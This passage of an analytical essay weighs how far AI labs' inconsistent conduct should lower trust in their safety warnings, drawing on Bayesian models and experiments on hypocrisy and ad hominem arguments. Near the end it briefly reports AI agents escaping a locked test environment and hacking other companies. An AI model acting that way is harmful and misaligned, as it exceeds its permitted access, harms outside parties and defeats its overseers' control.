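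Distrust removes about 70 percent of what the routine assurance added to the outsider's belief, but only about 20 percent of what the admission added. Even if r were as low as 0.10, the admission would still raise her belief from 0.30 to 0.58, while the assurance would raise it only to 0.32. A critic who dismisses a lab's claim that its model is safe but quotes the same lab's report of an accident is therefore being consistent, though people sometimes call this cherry-picking.

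A lab's warnings are harder to place. Some critics think that labs warn of catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful, in which case an insincere lab would be keen to issue such warnings and q might be 0.8. Others point out that the warnings frighten customers and invite regulation, so q might be 0.2. With r at 0.70, the outsider's belief ends up at 0.63 if the critics are right and 0.84 if the others are. q also depends on the audience. Anthropic's warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks" seems to go against its interest in selling them shares, but companies list risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so q is higher than it first appears.

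When q is close to 1, the lab's silence is very informative. If the trusted lab in the bottom row did not give its routine assurance about a new model, that omission would count about 48 to 1 against the model's safety. Hahn and her co-authors have studied a milder version of this effect under the name "damned by faint praise". A reference letter that says only that a university applicant is punctual and polite can lower a reader's opinion of him, because a referee with anything better to say would have said it. The effect depends on what the referee could know. A safety report that describes a model's polite responses at length but never mentions biological weapons should worry a reader if the lab tests its models for that risk, and much less if the lab is a small company that has never done so.

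### Other witnesses

The more evidence an outsider has from elsewhere, the less the lab's character matters. Suppose scientists with no stake in any AI company have already raised her belief to 0.90. A warning from the trusted lab would raise it to 0.98, and the same warning from the lab that lobbied in secret would raise it to 0.95. Learning of the lobbying therefore lowers her final belief by about three percentage points, compared with 26 in the original example, where she started at 0.30.

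Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, use two examples to show that a speaker's loss of reliability matters less when the listener has other evidence. In the first, a woman recommends investing in her own company, and a listener with no other information is almost certain she is right (0.995) until he learns that she is a sociopath. If that halves her reliability, his confidence falls to 0.75. In the second, a doctor who advises a patient to quit smoking turns out to smoke. The same loss of reliability lowers the patient's confidence only from 0.999 to 0.92, because he already knew that smoking was bad for him. Similarly, a lab's inconsistent conduct should weaken its assurance about an unreleased model more than its general warning about AI, because outsiders have less independent evidence about the model.

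Independent witnesses can also restore a source's reputation. Merdes and colleagues describe Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccines cause autism. Anna believes the claim is false, so she should trust him less. By the same logic, our outsider thought serious danger was unlikely, so she should trust the lab less when it issues its warning. The warning alone lowers r from 0.70 to 0.58. (The values of r in the first table exclude this drop because the formula already allows for it, and including it would count the warning twice.) If a second source, equally trusted and entirely independent, then gives the same warning, her belief in the danger rises to 0.93 and her r for the lab rises to 0.77, above its starting value.

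In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) tested whether people do this. Participants heard several sources in turn assert something unlikely. Their trust dipped after the first report, rose as the other sources agreed, and fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as the same poor school. Madsen and colleagues give the example of three economists who each predict a crash and turn out to work for the same company.

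Executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They were endorsing a text that someone else wrote, and they work in an industry where people read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Their agreement is some evidence of the risk, but weaker evidence than two separate investigations that reached the same result.

### What a list of damaging examples leaves out

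Outsiders rarely see a lab's whole record. They usually see only the parts that someone chose to show them, and critics have a reason to choose the bad parts. A critic's list can therefore mislead badly even if every item on it is accurate.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a lab makes fifty decisions in a year that outsiders could count for or against it. If the lab is sincere, 20 percent of them would look bad, compared with 40 percent if it is insincere. A critic then publishes nine that look bad, as many as Nathan Calvin listed for Anthropic.

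The critic's nine bad decisions should lower an outsider's r only from 0.70 to 0.62. The critic looked for bad decisions and left out the others, so the outsider has learned only that there were at least nine. A sincere lab would make at least nine in about 69 percent of years, and an insincere one would almost always do so. If she instead treated the nine as separate pieces of evidence, each half as likely to come from a sincere lab as from an insincere one, she would halve the odds on sincerity nine times. That would divide them by 512 and lower r to less than 0.01.

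If she now learns that there were exactly nine and the other forty-one decisions looked fine, she should trust the lab *more* than she did at the start. Nine out of fifty is 18 percent, about what she expected from a sincere lab and less than half of what she expected from an insincere one.

Real decisions vary more than this. A critic can fairly say that one secret betrayal can outweigh forty-one decent choices, especially if most of those required no sacrifice. But the argument then rests on the betrayal, and the other eight items add less than you would expect from their number.

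Labs are selective in the opposite direction. A company's website lists its good decisions, so an outsider who reads about a model held back for four months should ask how many others the company released on schedule. Reading both the critics' list and the company's doesn't provide a full record, because each side chose what to include. It would help more if critics settled on a set of questions before seeing the answers and asked them about every company.

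A short list of complaints from a hostile expert can even be reassuring. If a critic knows a lab well, has strong reason to attack it, and can cite nothing worse than a late report, that is fairly good evidence that the lab has behaved well.

### How people actually discount a source

Psychologists have tested whether people combine the source and the content of an argument in roughly this way. In the first of two experiments by Hahn and colleagues, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects, which he read in either the journal *Science* or a junk email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be from 0 to 10. They gave higher ratings for the better source and for the stronger evidence, and especially high ratings when the two were combined. This extra effect of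 the combination was significant, though far smaller than the effect of the source by itself. It fits the Bayesian account, in which a doubtful source weakens strong evidence more than it weakens weak evidence.

In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading an argument that it would. The argument came from a consumer watchdog or a junk email, and relied on statistics, praise from sports people, or little more than the drink's bubbles. The watchdog was significantly more persuasive than the email only when the argument relied on praise. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, in which the source should matter most for arguments of middling strength. It is still a little worrying that the statistics were so persuasive in a junk email, since a spammer can make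 up a number as easily as a quotation. Readers of a lab's technical report could also be persuaded by statistics without giving enough weight to their source.

Oaksford and Hahn tested tu quoque along with other personal attacks. They gave 32 psychology students at Birkbeck College sixteen dialogues in which one person has formed a view after listening to a speaker, and a second person attacks the speaker. In the tu quoque dialogue, the speaker has criticised other people's statistics, and the attacker replies that the speaker's own statistics are not good enough. The students estimated how strongly the first person should believe the disputed claim. Averaged over all the dialogues, their estimate fell from 0.50 before the attack to 0.37 after it. When the first person had strongly believed that the speaker was right about the statistics, the tu quoque reply lowered the estimate from 0.74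 to 0.51.

A Bayesian model with reliability set at 0.99 before the attack and 0.5 after it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the averages. The researchers adjusted four priors by hand to fit eight averages, which makes the close fit less impressive. The attacker in each dialogue also asserts that the claim is false before giving a reason, so the assertion may account for some of the drop. Tu quoque worked about as well as the attack in a comparison dialogue, where a scientist boasts of her integrity and the reply is that she has twice been caught tampering with results. Her conduct refutes her boast, whereas a man's own bad statistics don't show that he is wrong about someone else's. With only one scenario for each kind of attack, it is hard to know how much weight to give this result.

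People can disapprove of a personal attack and still be swayed by it. Participants in earlier experiments by the argumentation theorist Frans van Eemeren and his colleagues rated personal attacks as less reasonable than legitimate replies, but those ratings didn't show whether the attacks changed their beliefs. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, ran a version of van Eemeren's experiment that measured changes in belief, and found that people were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant as evidence. They doubt that jurors could ignore a witness's bad character even if a judge told them to. Telling the public that tu quoque is a fallacy probably wouldn't stop people from counting a lab's inconsistent conduct against its arguments either.

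People can also react too strongly to facts about a source. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), 439 college students and then 199 adults read scientific claims, each with an attack on the evidence, on the scientist, or on both. Accusing the scientist of past misconduct or a conflict of interest lowered readers' opinion of the claims as much as attacking the evidence did. A fatal flaw in a study removes all the support it gave a claim, while a financial interest should usually remove only some of it, so readers who treat the two alike are probably overreacting to the financial interest.

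*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports the clearest departure from the model of Bovens and Hartmann. The researchers asked 99 people to rate claims from 0 to 10, told them who had made each claim, and asked again. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised belief by about 1.8 points. Unreliable sources lowered it by about 0.7, and by about 1.7 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people online. Participants therefore counted an unreliable source's word as evidence against the claim instead of ignoring it.

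Some of them may have had a good reason, since a drug addict who recommends valium could have his own motive. But if people treat labs the same way, part of the public will hear that a lab is insincere about the dangers of AI and conclude that the dangers are smaller than they had thought before the lab spoke. Using the figures in the first table, their belief would fall below 0.30 without any evidence of safety.

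Collins and colleagues also measured how a claim affects trust in its source. Among 131 people, an expected claim raised the speaker's perceived reliability by about 0.5 points and an unexpected one lowered it by about 1.1, though the repeat experiment clearly confirmed only the rise. In a final experiment with 416 people, a speaker who opened with an expected claim was about 0.6 points more convincing on an unrelated topic than one who opened with a surprising one.

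This is reasonable up to a point, but it helps to explain why people repeat the same arguments about hypocrisy without settling them. Suppose two people both start by giving a lab a 0.70 chance of being reliable, but a sceptic puts the probability of serious danger at 0.05 and a believer puts it at 0.90. After a single warning, the sceptic's r falls to 0.19 and the believer's rises to 0.81, though neither has learned anything about the lab's conduct. If they then argue about whether the lab is sincere, much of their disagreement is about the danger.

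### Where do the numbers come from?

Nobody has measured how often sincere labs secretly oppose rules that they claim to want, so the 0.10 in the worked example is a guess. If the figure were 0.30, the outsider would end at 0.62 instead of 0.45, and if it were 0.02, she would end at 0.34. A critic or a defender of the lab could therefore choose a figure that gives the answer they want and present that answer as a mathematical result.

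Defenders of the Bayesian approach can answer that these probabilities are meant to be degrees of belief, which differ between people. The calculation then shows what a person's own starting assumptions commit her to. This is not proof, but it has some use in an argument, because the critic must say how likely a sincere lab would be to do the same thing.

Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, add that a listener can judge a source's credibility rationally only by anchoring it in some knowledge they share. An outsider can check a lab's published predictions against events, or its claims about a released model against her own use of it, and use the results to estimate r. She has no such anchor for claims about a model she has never seen.

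The single number r also combines expertise, the ability to give accurate information, with trustworthiness, the intention to give it. Madsen and colleagues separate the two, using the example of a carpenter who knows all about wood but has surplus stock to sell. Inconsistent conduct is mostly evidence about intention. A lab could be sincere in its warnings and still be wrong, since no one has much experience of forecasting AI catastrophes. Bovens and Hartmann's model does not allow for this, because its reliable sources never make mistakes. The outsider should therefore start with a lower r for a warning about the distant future than for a report of last week's test. Her belief in the warning would then fall less if the lab turned out to be insincere.

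A deeper problem with the calculation is that labs know they are being watched and can choose their conduct to influence what outsiders conclude. Suppose a sincere lab would delay a model over safety concerns with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. A delay is then good evidence of sincerity and raises r from 0.70 to 0.93. Once insincere labs notice that delays earn trust, some will arrange a few that barely affect their business. If their probability of delaying rises to 0.5, the same delay raises r only to 0.74. Conduct that a lab expects to stay secret is therefore more informative.

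The same pressure can affect what a lab says. The economists Ottaviani and Sorensen model an expert who mainly wants to look able and knows that an evaluator will later compare the report with the facts. Such an expert may have reason to shade an alarming private finding towards what everyone expects, in case the finding turns out to be wrong. Results from Collins and colleagues suggest that the expert can benefit even before that comparison, because listeners trust people who tell them what they already think.

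A long record of honesty also doesn't show that a lab will be honest when more is at stake. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows why people whose motives are uncertain benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. An outsider who has checked a hundred of a lab's minor reports and found them all correct has good reason to believe the next minor report. She has much less reason to believe a report on which a trillion-dollar valuation depends, because a dishonest lab would have been accurate in the minor reports too.

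## Is the anger people feel at hypocrites a good guide?

When the outsider in the worked examples learns something about a lab, she adjusts a number without getting angry. Most people get angry when they catch a hypocrite, and that anger often determines whether they keep listening. If their anger rises and falls with the facts that ought to change her numbers, they could follow it instead of doing the calculation and reach roughly the right conclusion.

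Philosophers disagree about what anger at hypocrites responds to. Some think hypocrites treat other people unfairly, and others think they mislead people about their commitments. The difference matters here because a habit of misleading people is a strong reason to doubt what someone says, and unfairness is only a weak one.

### The right to blame

Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, begin with Jeff and Kate, who both cheat to get high scores on the American law school entrance test. If Jeff condemned Kate for cheating, she would probably tell him that he was in no position to talk. Fritz and Miller would agree, because Jeff makes an unjustified exception of himself, which they see as a rejection of the moral equality of persons. They argue that this equality gives people the standing to blame others, so by rejecting it, Jeff loses his own standing. The philosopher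 R. Jay Wallace reaches a similar view by considering the harm that blame does. He argues that everyone has an interest in avoiding disapproval, and that the hypocrite protects his own interest while ignoring other people's.

But Kate still cheated. This complaint applies even less to a lab's warning, which need not blame anyone. An arsonist who shouts that the building is on fire is in no position to criticise others for it, but everyone inside should still leave. Standing matters more when a lab demands a sacrifice. Rivals may fairly refuse to stop training models if the company asking them won't stop either. But that gives a legislator no reason to reject a rule that would stop every lab.

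Many philosophers think that people also lose standing to condemn someone if they would have done the same thing in that person's place. *Subjunctive Hypocrisy* (Isserow 2022) argues instead that only actual hypocrisy removes standing. On her view, an academic who would have raced if she had been running Anthropic can still condemn it for racing, but a signatory of the MisAnthropic letter whose own company is racing cannot.

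Isserow and Klein propose that hypocrites are people who have undermined their claim to moral authority, a status that a person holds within a community. They think outrage at hypocrites is often justified. This account fits Anthropic's situation better than the accounts of blame do. Losing moral authority would do more damage to Anthropic's "race to the top", which depends on other labs following its example, than to any of its warnings.

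### Why punish inconsistency at all?

Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and who admires vegans, will still object to a person who preaches veganism and then orders a steak. Schaefer and Jeffers (2025), in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, find this puzzling because we usually add up the good and bad in what a person does, so that defending human rights counts in a shoplifter's favour. With hypocrisy, the good words make the speaker look worse, even to people who don't object to the conduct.

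Their explanation is that a norm against hypocrisy makes moral talk more reliable, which they illustrate with a signalling game. A vegan organisation is hiring for a comfortable job. A proportion p of the applicants are committed vegans and the rest eat meat, but anyone can claim to be a vegan. An applicant's payoff is 1 if she gets the job and 0 if she doesn't. The organisation's payoff is 1 for hiring a vegan, 0 for hiring a meat-eater, and some amount a between 0 and 1 for hiring nobody.

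If lying has no downside, every applicant claims to be a vegan and the claim carries no information. The organisation's expected payoff from hiring is p, so it should hire only if p is greater than a. Either it takes on some meat-eaters or it turns away vegans it would have liked to employ. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because both types of applicant behave alike.

Now suppose that people punish anyone whose conduct contradicts her words, so that a false claim carries an expected penalty of c. A meat-eater who gets the job by lying receives 1 − c. If c is greater than 1, she does better by telling the truth, and the organisation can believe anyone who claims to be a vegan. If c is less than 1, she will still lie whenever the lie would get her the job.

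The less often people catch hypocrites, the harsher the punishment has to be to deter them. If people catch one in five, the punishment has to be more than five times as large as what the liar gains. This is one reason to be wary of anger as a guide to belief. Punishment may need to be severe to make up for the hypocrites who escape, but their escape is no reason to doubt a caught hypocrite more than the evidence warrants. An outsider could be right to be furious with a lab while lowering her trust in it only slightly.

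The norm may also work less well on labs than on job applicants. A reputation for safety can help a lab attract staff and customers and win over regulators, so scorn would have to be very damaging to outweigh those benefits. In the game, a meat-eater who admits the truth doesn't get the job, but a lab that says nothing about safety can still sell its models. A strict norm against hypocrisy might therefore lead labs to talk less about safety instead of taking more care.

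Schaefer and Jeffers acknowledge that people abuse the norm against hypocrisy. Much of the criticism of Al Gore's large house and air travel came from right-wing commentators who normally have no objection to either. Schaefer and Jeffers suggest giving extra credit to people who give something up to expose hypocrisy on their own side. By that measure, a complaint about Anthropic from Nate Soares, who shares its fears about AI, deserves more credit than the same complaint from the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, though an angry reader may not notice the difference.

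### Worse than a liar

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) provides experimental support for the idea that hypocrites send a false signal. The Association for Psychological Science describes its five studies in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the first, 619 people read about characters who might have done something wrong, such as a student who might have cheated on a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they had no information about what the character did. They seem to have treated condemnation as a sign of good conduct and ignored it when they had better evidence.

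The second study found that condemning a behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying outright "I don't do that". If the same is true of companies, a lab improves its reputation more by condemning carelessness in the industry than by calling itself careful. It is also less likely to say something false that way.

In the third study, a character illegally downloaded music. Participants thought worse of him if he had condemned illegal downloading than if he had falsely denied doing it. This is defensible as a judgement of his character, since the condemnation may have misled people more effectively and was also unfair to others, but it looks like the wrong way to decide whom to believe. Suppose one lab falsely reports that it tested a model for dangerous abilities, and another criticises its rivals for skipping such tests while skipping them itself. The second lab may well attract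 more contempt, but an outsider reading the next safety report should worry more about the first, because it has already put a false statement in one.

The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behaviour but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Jillian Jordan, the lead author, concludes that people dislike hypocrites entirely because of their false signalling. This may be too strong, because a person who admits to the fault he condemns has also stopped making an exception of himself. Fritz and Miller's account could therefore explain the result too.

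A confession helps only if hypocrites admit to doing what they condemn. In the last study, hypocrites admitted to a different but equally serious wrong, and participants did not forgive them. By this standard, a lab that condemns racing would need to admit that it races, and a frank apology for a privacy breach wouldn't help.

Dario Amodei is open about Anthropic's place at the frontier, but he defends it as the right strategy rather than confessing it as a failing. A confession would not make the conduct less dangerous. If people completely forgive hypocrites who confess, they may stop paying attention to what those hypocrites are still doing.

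### The climate scientist's energy bill

Climate researchers have faced the hypocrisy objection for much longer than AI labs have. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, asked 3,646 Americans online to imagine a talk by a leading climate scientist with more than 150 publications. He advises the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport, then recommends one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax, more nuclear power or more investment in renewable energy. Someone in the audience asks how much energy he uses himself. In half the versions, he has a modest home, a low bill and efficient appliances. In the other half, he has a large home and a high bill, and has done nothing to reduce it.

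On a scale from −1 to +1, participants rated the frugal scientist's credibility at +0.51 on average and the wasteful one's at +0.07. The researchers had found a similar gap three years earlier, between +0.55 and 0.00.

Some of the 0.44 difference in credibility comes from participants reporting the inconsistency they had read about, which is weak evidence of whether they would believe the researcher on climate science. The credibility score combines six statements, including that his behaviour is consistent with his advice and that he has good reasons for his behaviour. Anyone who had followed the story would have agreed with the first of these for the frugal scientist and disagreed for the wasteful one. A complete reversal on that statement alone would move the score by 0.33, three-quarters of the difference.

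Support for his policies is a cleaner test. It fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six, and by a statistically insignificant 0.07 for renewable energy, the most popular.

A scientist's high energy bill has no bearing on whether the carbon tax he recommends would reduce emissions, which depends on how millions of other people respond to higher prices. If anything, the bill counts slightly in his favour. The tax would fall on petrol and electricity, with other taxes cut to match, so it would probably cost him more than his neighbours because his house is big and inefficient. His energy use also illustrates his argument that voluntary action isn't enough. The bill does bear on his advice to use less energy at home, because his failure to follow it may mean that it is harder than he says, or that he doesn't think it matters much.

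Participants' views on the tax moved in the wrong direction, but not very far. Their support for the typical policy fell by about 5 percent of the scale, while the man's credibility fell by 22 percent. They seem to have judged the man and the policy at least partly separately.

Attari and colleagues also report that credibility and policy support are closely linked. Among people who gave the scientist very low credibility, 26 of 34 opposed the carbon tax, and among those who gave him very high credibility, 69 of 81 supported it. They think credibility is plausibly the main cause of support, but people who dislike a tax may also think less of anyone who recommends it. There is a hint of this in their own data, where the scientist lost a little credibility, about 0.07 points, when the policy he recommended was nuclear power, although nothing else about him had changed.

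If people treat companies in the same way, critics who want AI regulation should be careful how they attack a lab that supports it. Suppose a lab backs a law requiring outside tests of new models but has never let outsiders test its own. Exposing this may be fair, but it may also reduce support for the law, even though the lab's conduct doesn't affect whether outside tests work. Critics could limit the damage by saying they want the law when they criticize the lab.

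### How much reform does it take?

A second experiment tested whether the scientist could recover his reputation. The 1,772 participants read that he still flew or used energy heavily, that he had cut down somewhat, or that he had changed completely. Both partial and complete reform restored his credibility to about that of someone with a low carbon footprint. Participants judged him mostly by his current behavior.

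This is sensible if the old conduct no longer tells us anything about him. But the partial reform at home consisted of efficient light bulbs and a thermostat adjustment that lowered his energy bill, while the complete reform included a smaller house, insulation and solar panels. The partial reform is cheap enough that someone who barely cares about the climate could make it, so it should have earned him much less trust than the complete one. The comparison with low-footprint scientists is also rough because their figures came from the earlier study, and nobody checked how long the recovered trust lasted.

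A lab that had lost the public's trust could exploit this by making a small, visible improvement, just as an insincere lab could by accepting a delay that did it little harm.

### Whose hypocrites?

Anger is a good guide only if it depends on what the hypocrite did, not on whether the observer likes the cause. *Climate Hypocrisy Attacks Are Bipartisan, but Their Impact Is Unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this with 962 Americans. In one story, Sofia drives her car every day for a month. Some participants also read that she had told her colleagues to switch to bicycles, while others read instead that she lived in a city apartment. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), ratings across four such stories averaged 4.44 without the preaching and 2.53 with it.

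The second experiment used social media posts about politicians who did things like promote the fossil fuel industry. The penalty for hypocrisy was smaller, with ratings falling from 3.49 to 2.83. Participants were more lenient towards politicians from their own side.

In both experiments, the penalty was larger among people who opposed climate policies than among those who supported them. One might have expected the reverse, since supporters have more to lose when an ally embarrasses the cause. Niella and colleagues suggest that opponents find comfort in comparing themselves with the hypocrite, because they don't act on climate change either but at least don't pretend to.

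People who think the danger from AI is exaggerated may be the angriest when a lab fails to act on its warnings. They would also be the most likely to treat their anger as confirmation that there was never much to worry about. They could ask themselves how they would react if a lab that shared their opinions had behaved the same way.

The anger didn't change how people gave money. Participants divided an imaginary $100 between an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and a neutral charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice with real money. Reading about hypocrisy, rather than harmful conduct without hypocrisy, made no significant difference to how they divided it. This is mildly reassuring, though none of the charities had any connection with the politicians in the posts.

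### Firm promises and hedged ones

Audiences can also punish a speaker for being candid. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people. Most of the studies compared speakers who say that lying is never okay with speakers who say that it is sometimes okay. In one study, 564 participants read a television interview with an invented politician from their own party and then learned that he had lied about who paid for his campaign. They rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 1 to 7, before and after learning of the lie.

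| What he said about lying | Before the lie came out | After |
|---|---|---|
| It is never okay | 4.80 | 3.05 |
| Nothing | 4.72 | 3.24 |
| It is sometimes okay | 2.41 | 1.86 |

The candidate who took a firm stance against lying and then lied lost the most support, and participants rated him the most hypocritical of the three. He still finished well ahead of the candidate who took a flexible stance and acted consistently with it. But he did no better, before or after the lie, than the candidate who had said nothing. So the firm stance earned him no extra votes, and the main effect was that the flexible stance reduced support.

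Two further studies tested trust with real bonuses at stake. Participants received a message from a partner who had a reason to deceive them, and could either rely on it or pay to check it. In the first of these, they relied on 46 percent of partners who had said lying is never okay, 45 percent of those who had said "rarely" and 29 percent of those who had said "sometimes". The figures in the second were 47, 42 and 31 percent.

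These averages combine partners who had lied in an earlier game with partners who had told the truth, and conduct could matter much more than words. Participants relied on only 20 percent of partners who had lied selfishly, compared with 60 percent of those who had told the truth at their own expense. After a selfish lie, participants also no longer rated the "never" partner as significantly more moral than the "sometimes" partner.

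There is some reason to be wary of someone who says that lying is sometimes okay. The partners in the game had given their views in an earlier survey, when they weren't trying to win votes, so their answers may well have revealed something about them. A politician's answer on television is weaker evidence, because he knows which answer people want. In another of the studies, local government officials predicted that voters would trust them more if they said lying was never okay and then lied than if they said it was sometimes okay and acted accordingly. If most politicians expect this, both the honest and the dishonest will say "never", and voters will learn little from the answer about who is honest.

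The results seem to conflict with those of Jordan and colleagues, whose participants forgave people who admitted their faults. But the honest hypocrite still calls the conduct wrong, whereas the flexible speaker says it is sometimes acceptable. Audiences appear to tolerate a speaker who falls short of a high standard better than one who announces a lower standard.

A lab faces a similar choice when it writes a pledge. It can promise never to release a model that fails a safety test, or it can promise to hold back such models unless a rival has already released something equally dangerous. If people react to labs as they did to the politician, they will trust the lab less as soon as it makes the hedged pledge, and the lab will be better off making the firm one even if it later breaks it. Saying nothing might work just as well for the lab.

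This extrapolation from individuals to companies could fail for several reasons. Huppert and colleagues studied general attitudes to lying, which differ from a specific promise about a product. Their participants judged a stranger after a single lie, while journalists and regulators can follow a lab for years and quote its old pledges. Readers may also accept a precise exception more easily than a vague "sometimes". But "rarely" did almost as well as "never", so a lab may be able to admit to limits without losing much trust.

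If the extrapolation holds, the public favors the wrong pledge. Suppose one lab firmly promises to hold back dangerous models and does so 60 percent of the time. Another makes a hedged promise, with an exception that applies in 20 percent of cases, and keeps its word in 95 percent of the rest. The second lab holds back 76 percent of its dangerous models, but the first sounds more trustworthy when they make their promises.

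## Does racing to build AI show that a lab does not believe its own warnings?

Critics find a lab's warnings hardest to reconcile with its decision to build AI at all. The labs say AI could kill everyone, yet they are building it as fast as they can, so critics argue that the labs can't believe what they say.

Racing to build AI shows that a lab doesn't believe its own warnings only if anyone who believed them would stop. That depends on what the lab thinks would happen if it stopped. Five explanations of racing are common, and only the first implies that the lab doesn't believe its warnings.

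| Why the lab races | Does it believe the warning? | What else it should then do |
|---|---|---|
| The warning is hype | No | Warn loudest when it has something to sell, go quiet when a warning would cost it something, and sound calmer in private |
| Competition traps it | Yes | Offer to stop if rivals stop, help to build ways of checking that they have, and slow down a little whenever it is well ahead |
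| It expects to build AI more safely than its rivals | Yes | Take measurably more care than they do, avoid speeding them up, and ease off if a more careful company takes the lead |
| It thinks the benefits justify the risk | Yes | Keep building even without rivals, but accept a delay that buys a lot of safety |
| Its incentives have bent its judgement | Yes, perhaps in a softened form | Revise its rules repeatedly in the direction that suits the business, with a sincere reason each time |

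The explanations can overlap, and people in the same company may race for different reasons. In the worked example, the outsider thought a sincere lab would race nearly as often as an insincere one, and the last four rows list the reasons for thinking so. To tell the explanations apart, she has to look at the conduct in the right-hand column.

### Is the warning hype?

Some critics suspect that AI labs warn of catastrophe to advertise their products, since a product that might end the world would have to be very powerful. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported this suspicion in June 2026, after Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days earlier. Two months before that, it had announced Mythos but declined to release it because it was too good at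 finding software flaws, which sceptics saw as a sales strategy.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. A company growing that fast is nearly always raising money or about to do so, so almost anything it publishes will come shortly before or after a deal.

Statements made before a lab had anything to sell are more useful. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". If warnings of extinction helped sell chatbots, one would expect him to have talked about extinction more as the business grew. A sceptic could answer that the warnings had already served their purpose by attracting money and staff. But executives elsewhere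 don't seem to have thought that such warnings were good for business. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

Soares criticizes Dario Amodei for an interview that is some of the best evidence against the claim that AI labs' warnings are hype. In September 2026, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and the nearest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". Soares has good reason to be annoyed, but an executive who used extinction as advertising would almost certainly have said yes.

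Amodei's own staff have been blunter. When Jacob Coxon resigned that month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting models to pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the probability above 10 percent within the next decade. Sincere employees don't prove that their bosses are sincere, since a cynical boss might find true believers useful. Still, some of the company's harshest critics accept that Amodei means what he says. Karpf says he thinks Amodei believes his own statements, and that the same can't be said of Altman or Elon Musk. Karpf may be wrong about any of the three, but he is right to consider each company separately.

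The sceptics in June also suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what its systems could do, but later events have undermined that suspicion. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Neither event shows that AI will kill everyone, but the products are as powerful as claimed in what the sceptics took to be advertising.

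Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". She thinks it has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from the chatbots people use now. This complaint often gets lumped in with hype, but it could apply even to an executive who believes all of his own warnings.

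### Nobody rushes the robber alone

Someone can also draw a conclusion from racing without questioning the lab's sincerity. In TQ6, the last of Aikin's schemata, a speaker's failure to follow a plan is evidence that the plan can't work. Applied to a lab that calls for slower AI development, it goes roughly like this:

1. The lab proposes that AI companies slow down.
2. If it thinks it should slow down, it will do so unless something gets in the way.
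3. Three things could get in the way. The lab may lack the means, its circumstances may differ from those in the proposal, or the plan may be impracticable.
4. The lab has the means, and its circumstances are the same.
5. The lab doesn't slow down.
6. Therefore slowing down is impracticable, and since nobody is obliged to do what can't be done, companies don't have to.

This conclusion helps people who oppose a slowdown rather than the critics who complain about racing. It is also much more modest than the logical reading, because AI could be deadly even if slowing down is hopeless.

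Aikin's reply addresses the fourth step. He imagines a train robbery. If all the passengers rush the robber, they will overpower him, but if only one or two try, he will shoot them. A passenger who says "we should all rush him" and stays in his seat is not a hypocrite, because he proposed that everyone act together. Staying seated shows only that rushing alone is a bad idea, which he never denied. Aikin has Al Gore's flights in mind. Gore could stop flying, but he would make a large sacrifice and the same airports would keep operating.

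Aikin goes further with a move he calls "tu quoque judo", in which the speaker turns the accusation against the accuser. If even Gore, who is rich, motivated and tired of being criticized for his flights, can't give them up, then the economy must depend on carbon as heavily as he says, and his failure supports his case for government action.

Labs often argue that competition prevents them from slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from the summer of 2026 that asks the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If that is true, continued racing is further evidence that governments have to intervene.

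A cynical lab can say "we can't stop, which is why you must make us" as easily as a sincere one, and racing faster makes the argument look stronger. So an outsider who accepts the argument for joint action has learned nothing about whether the lab believes its own warnings.

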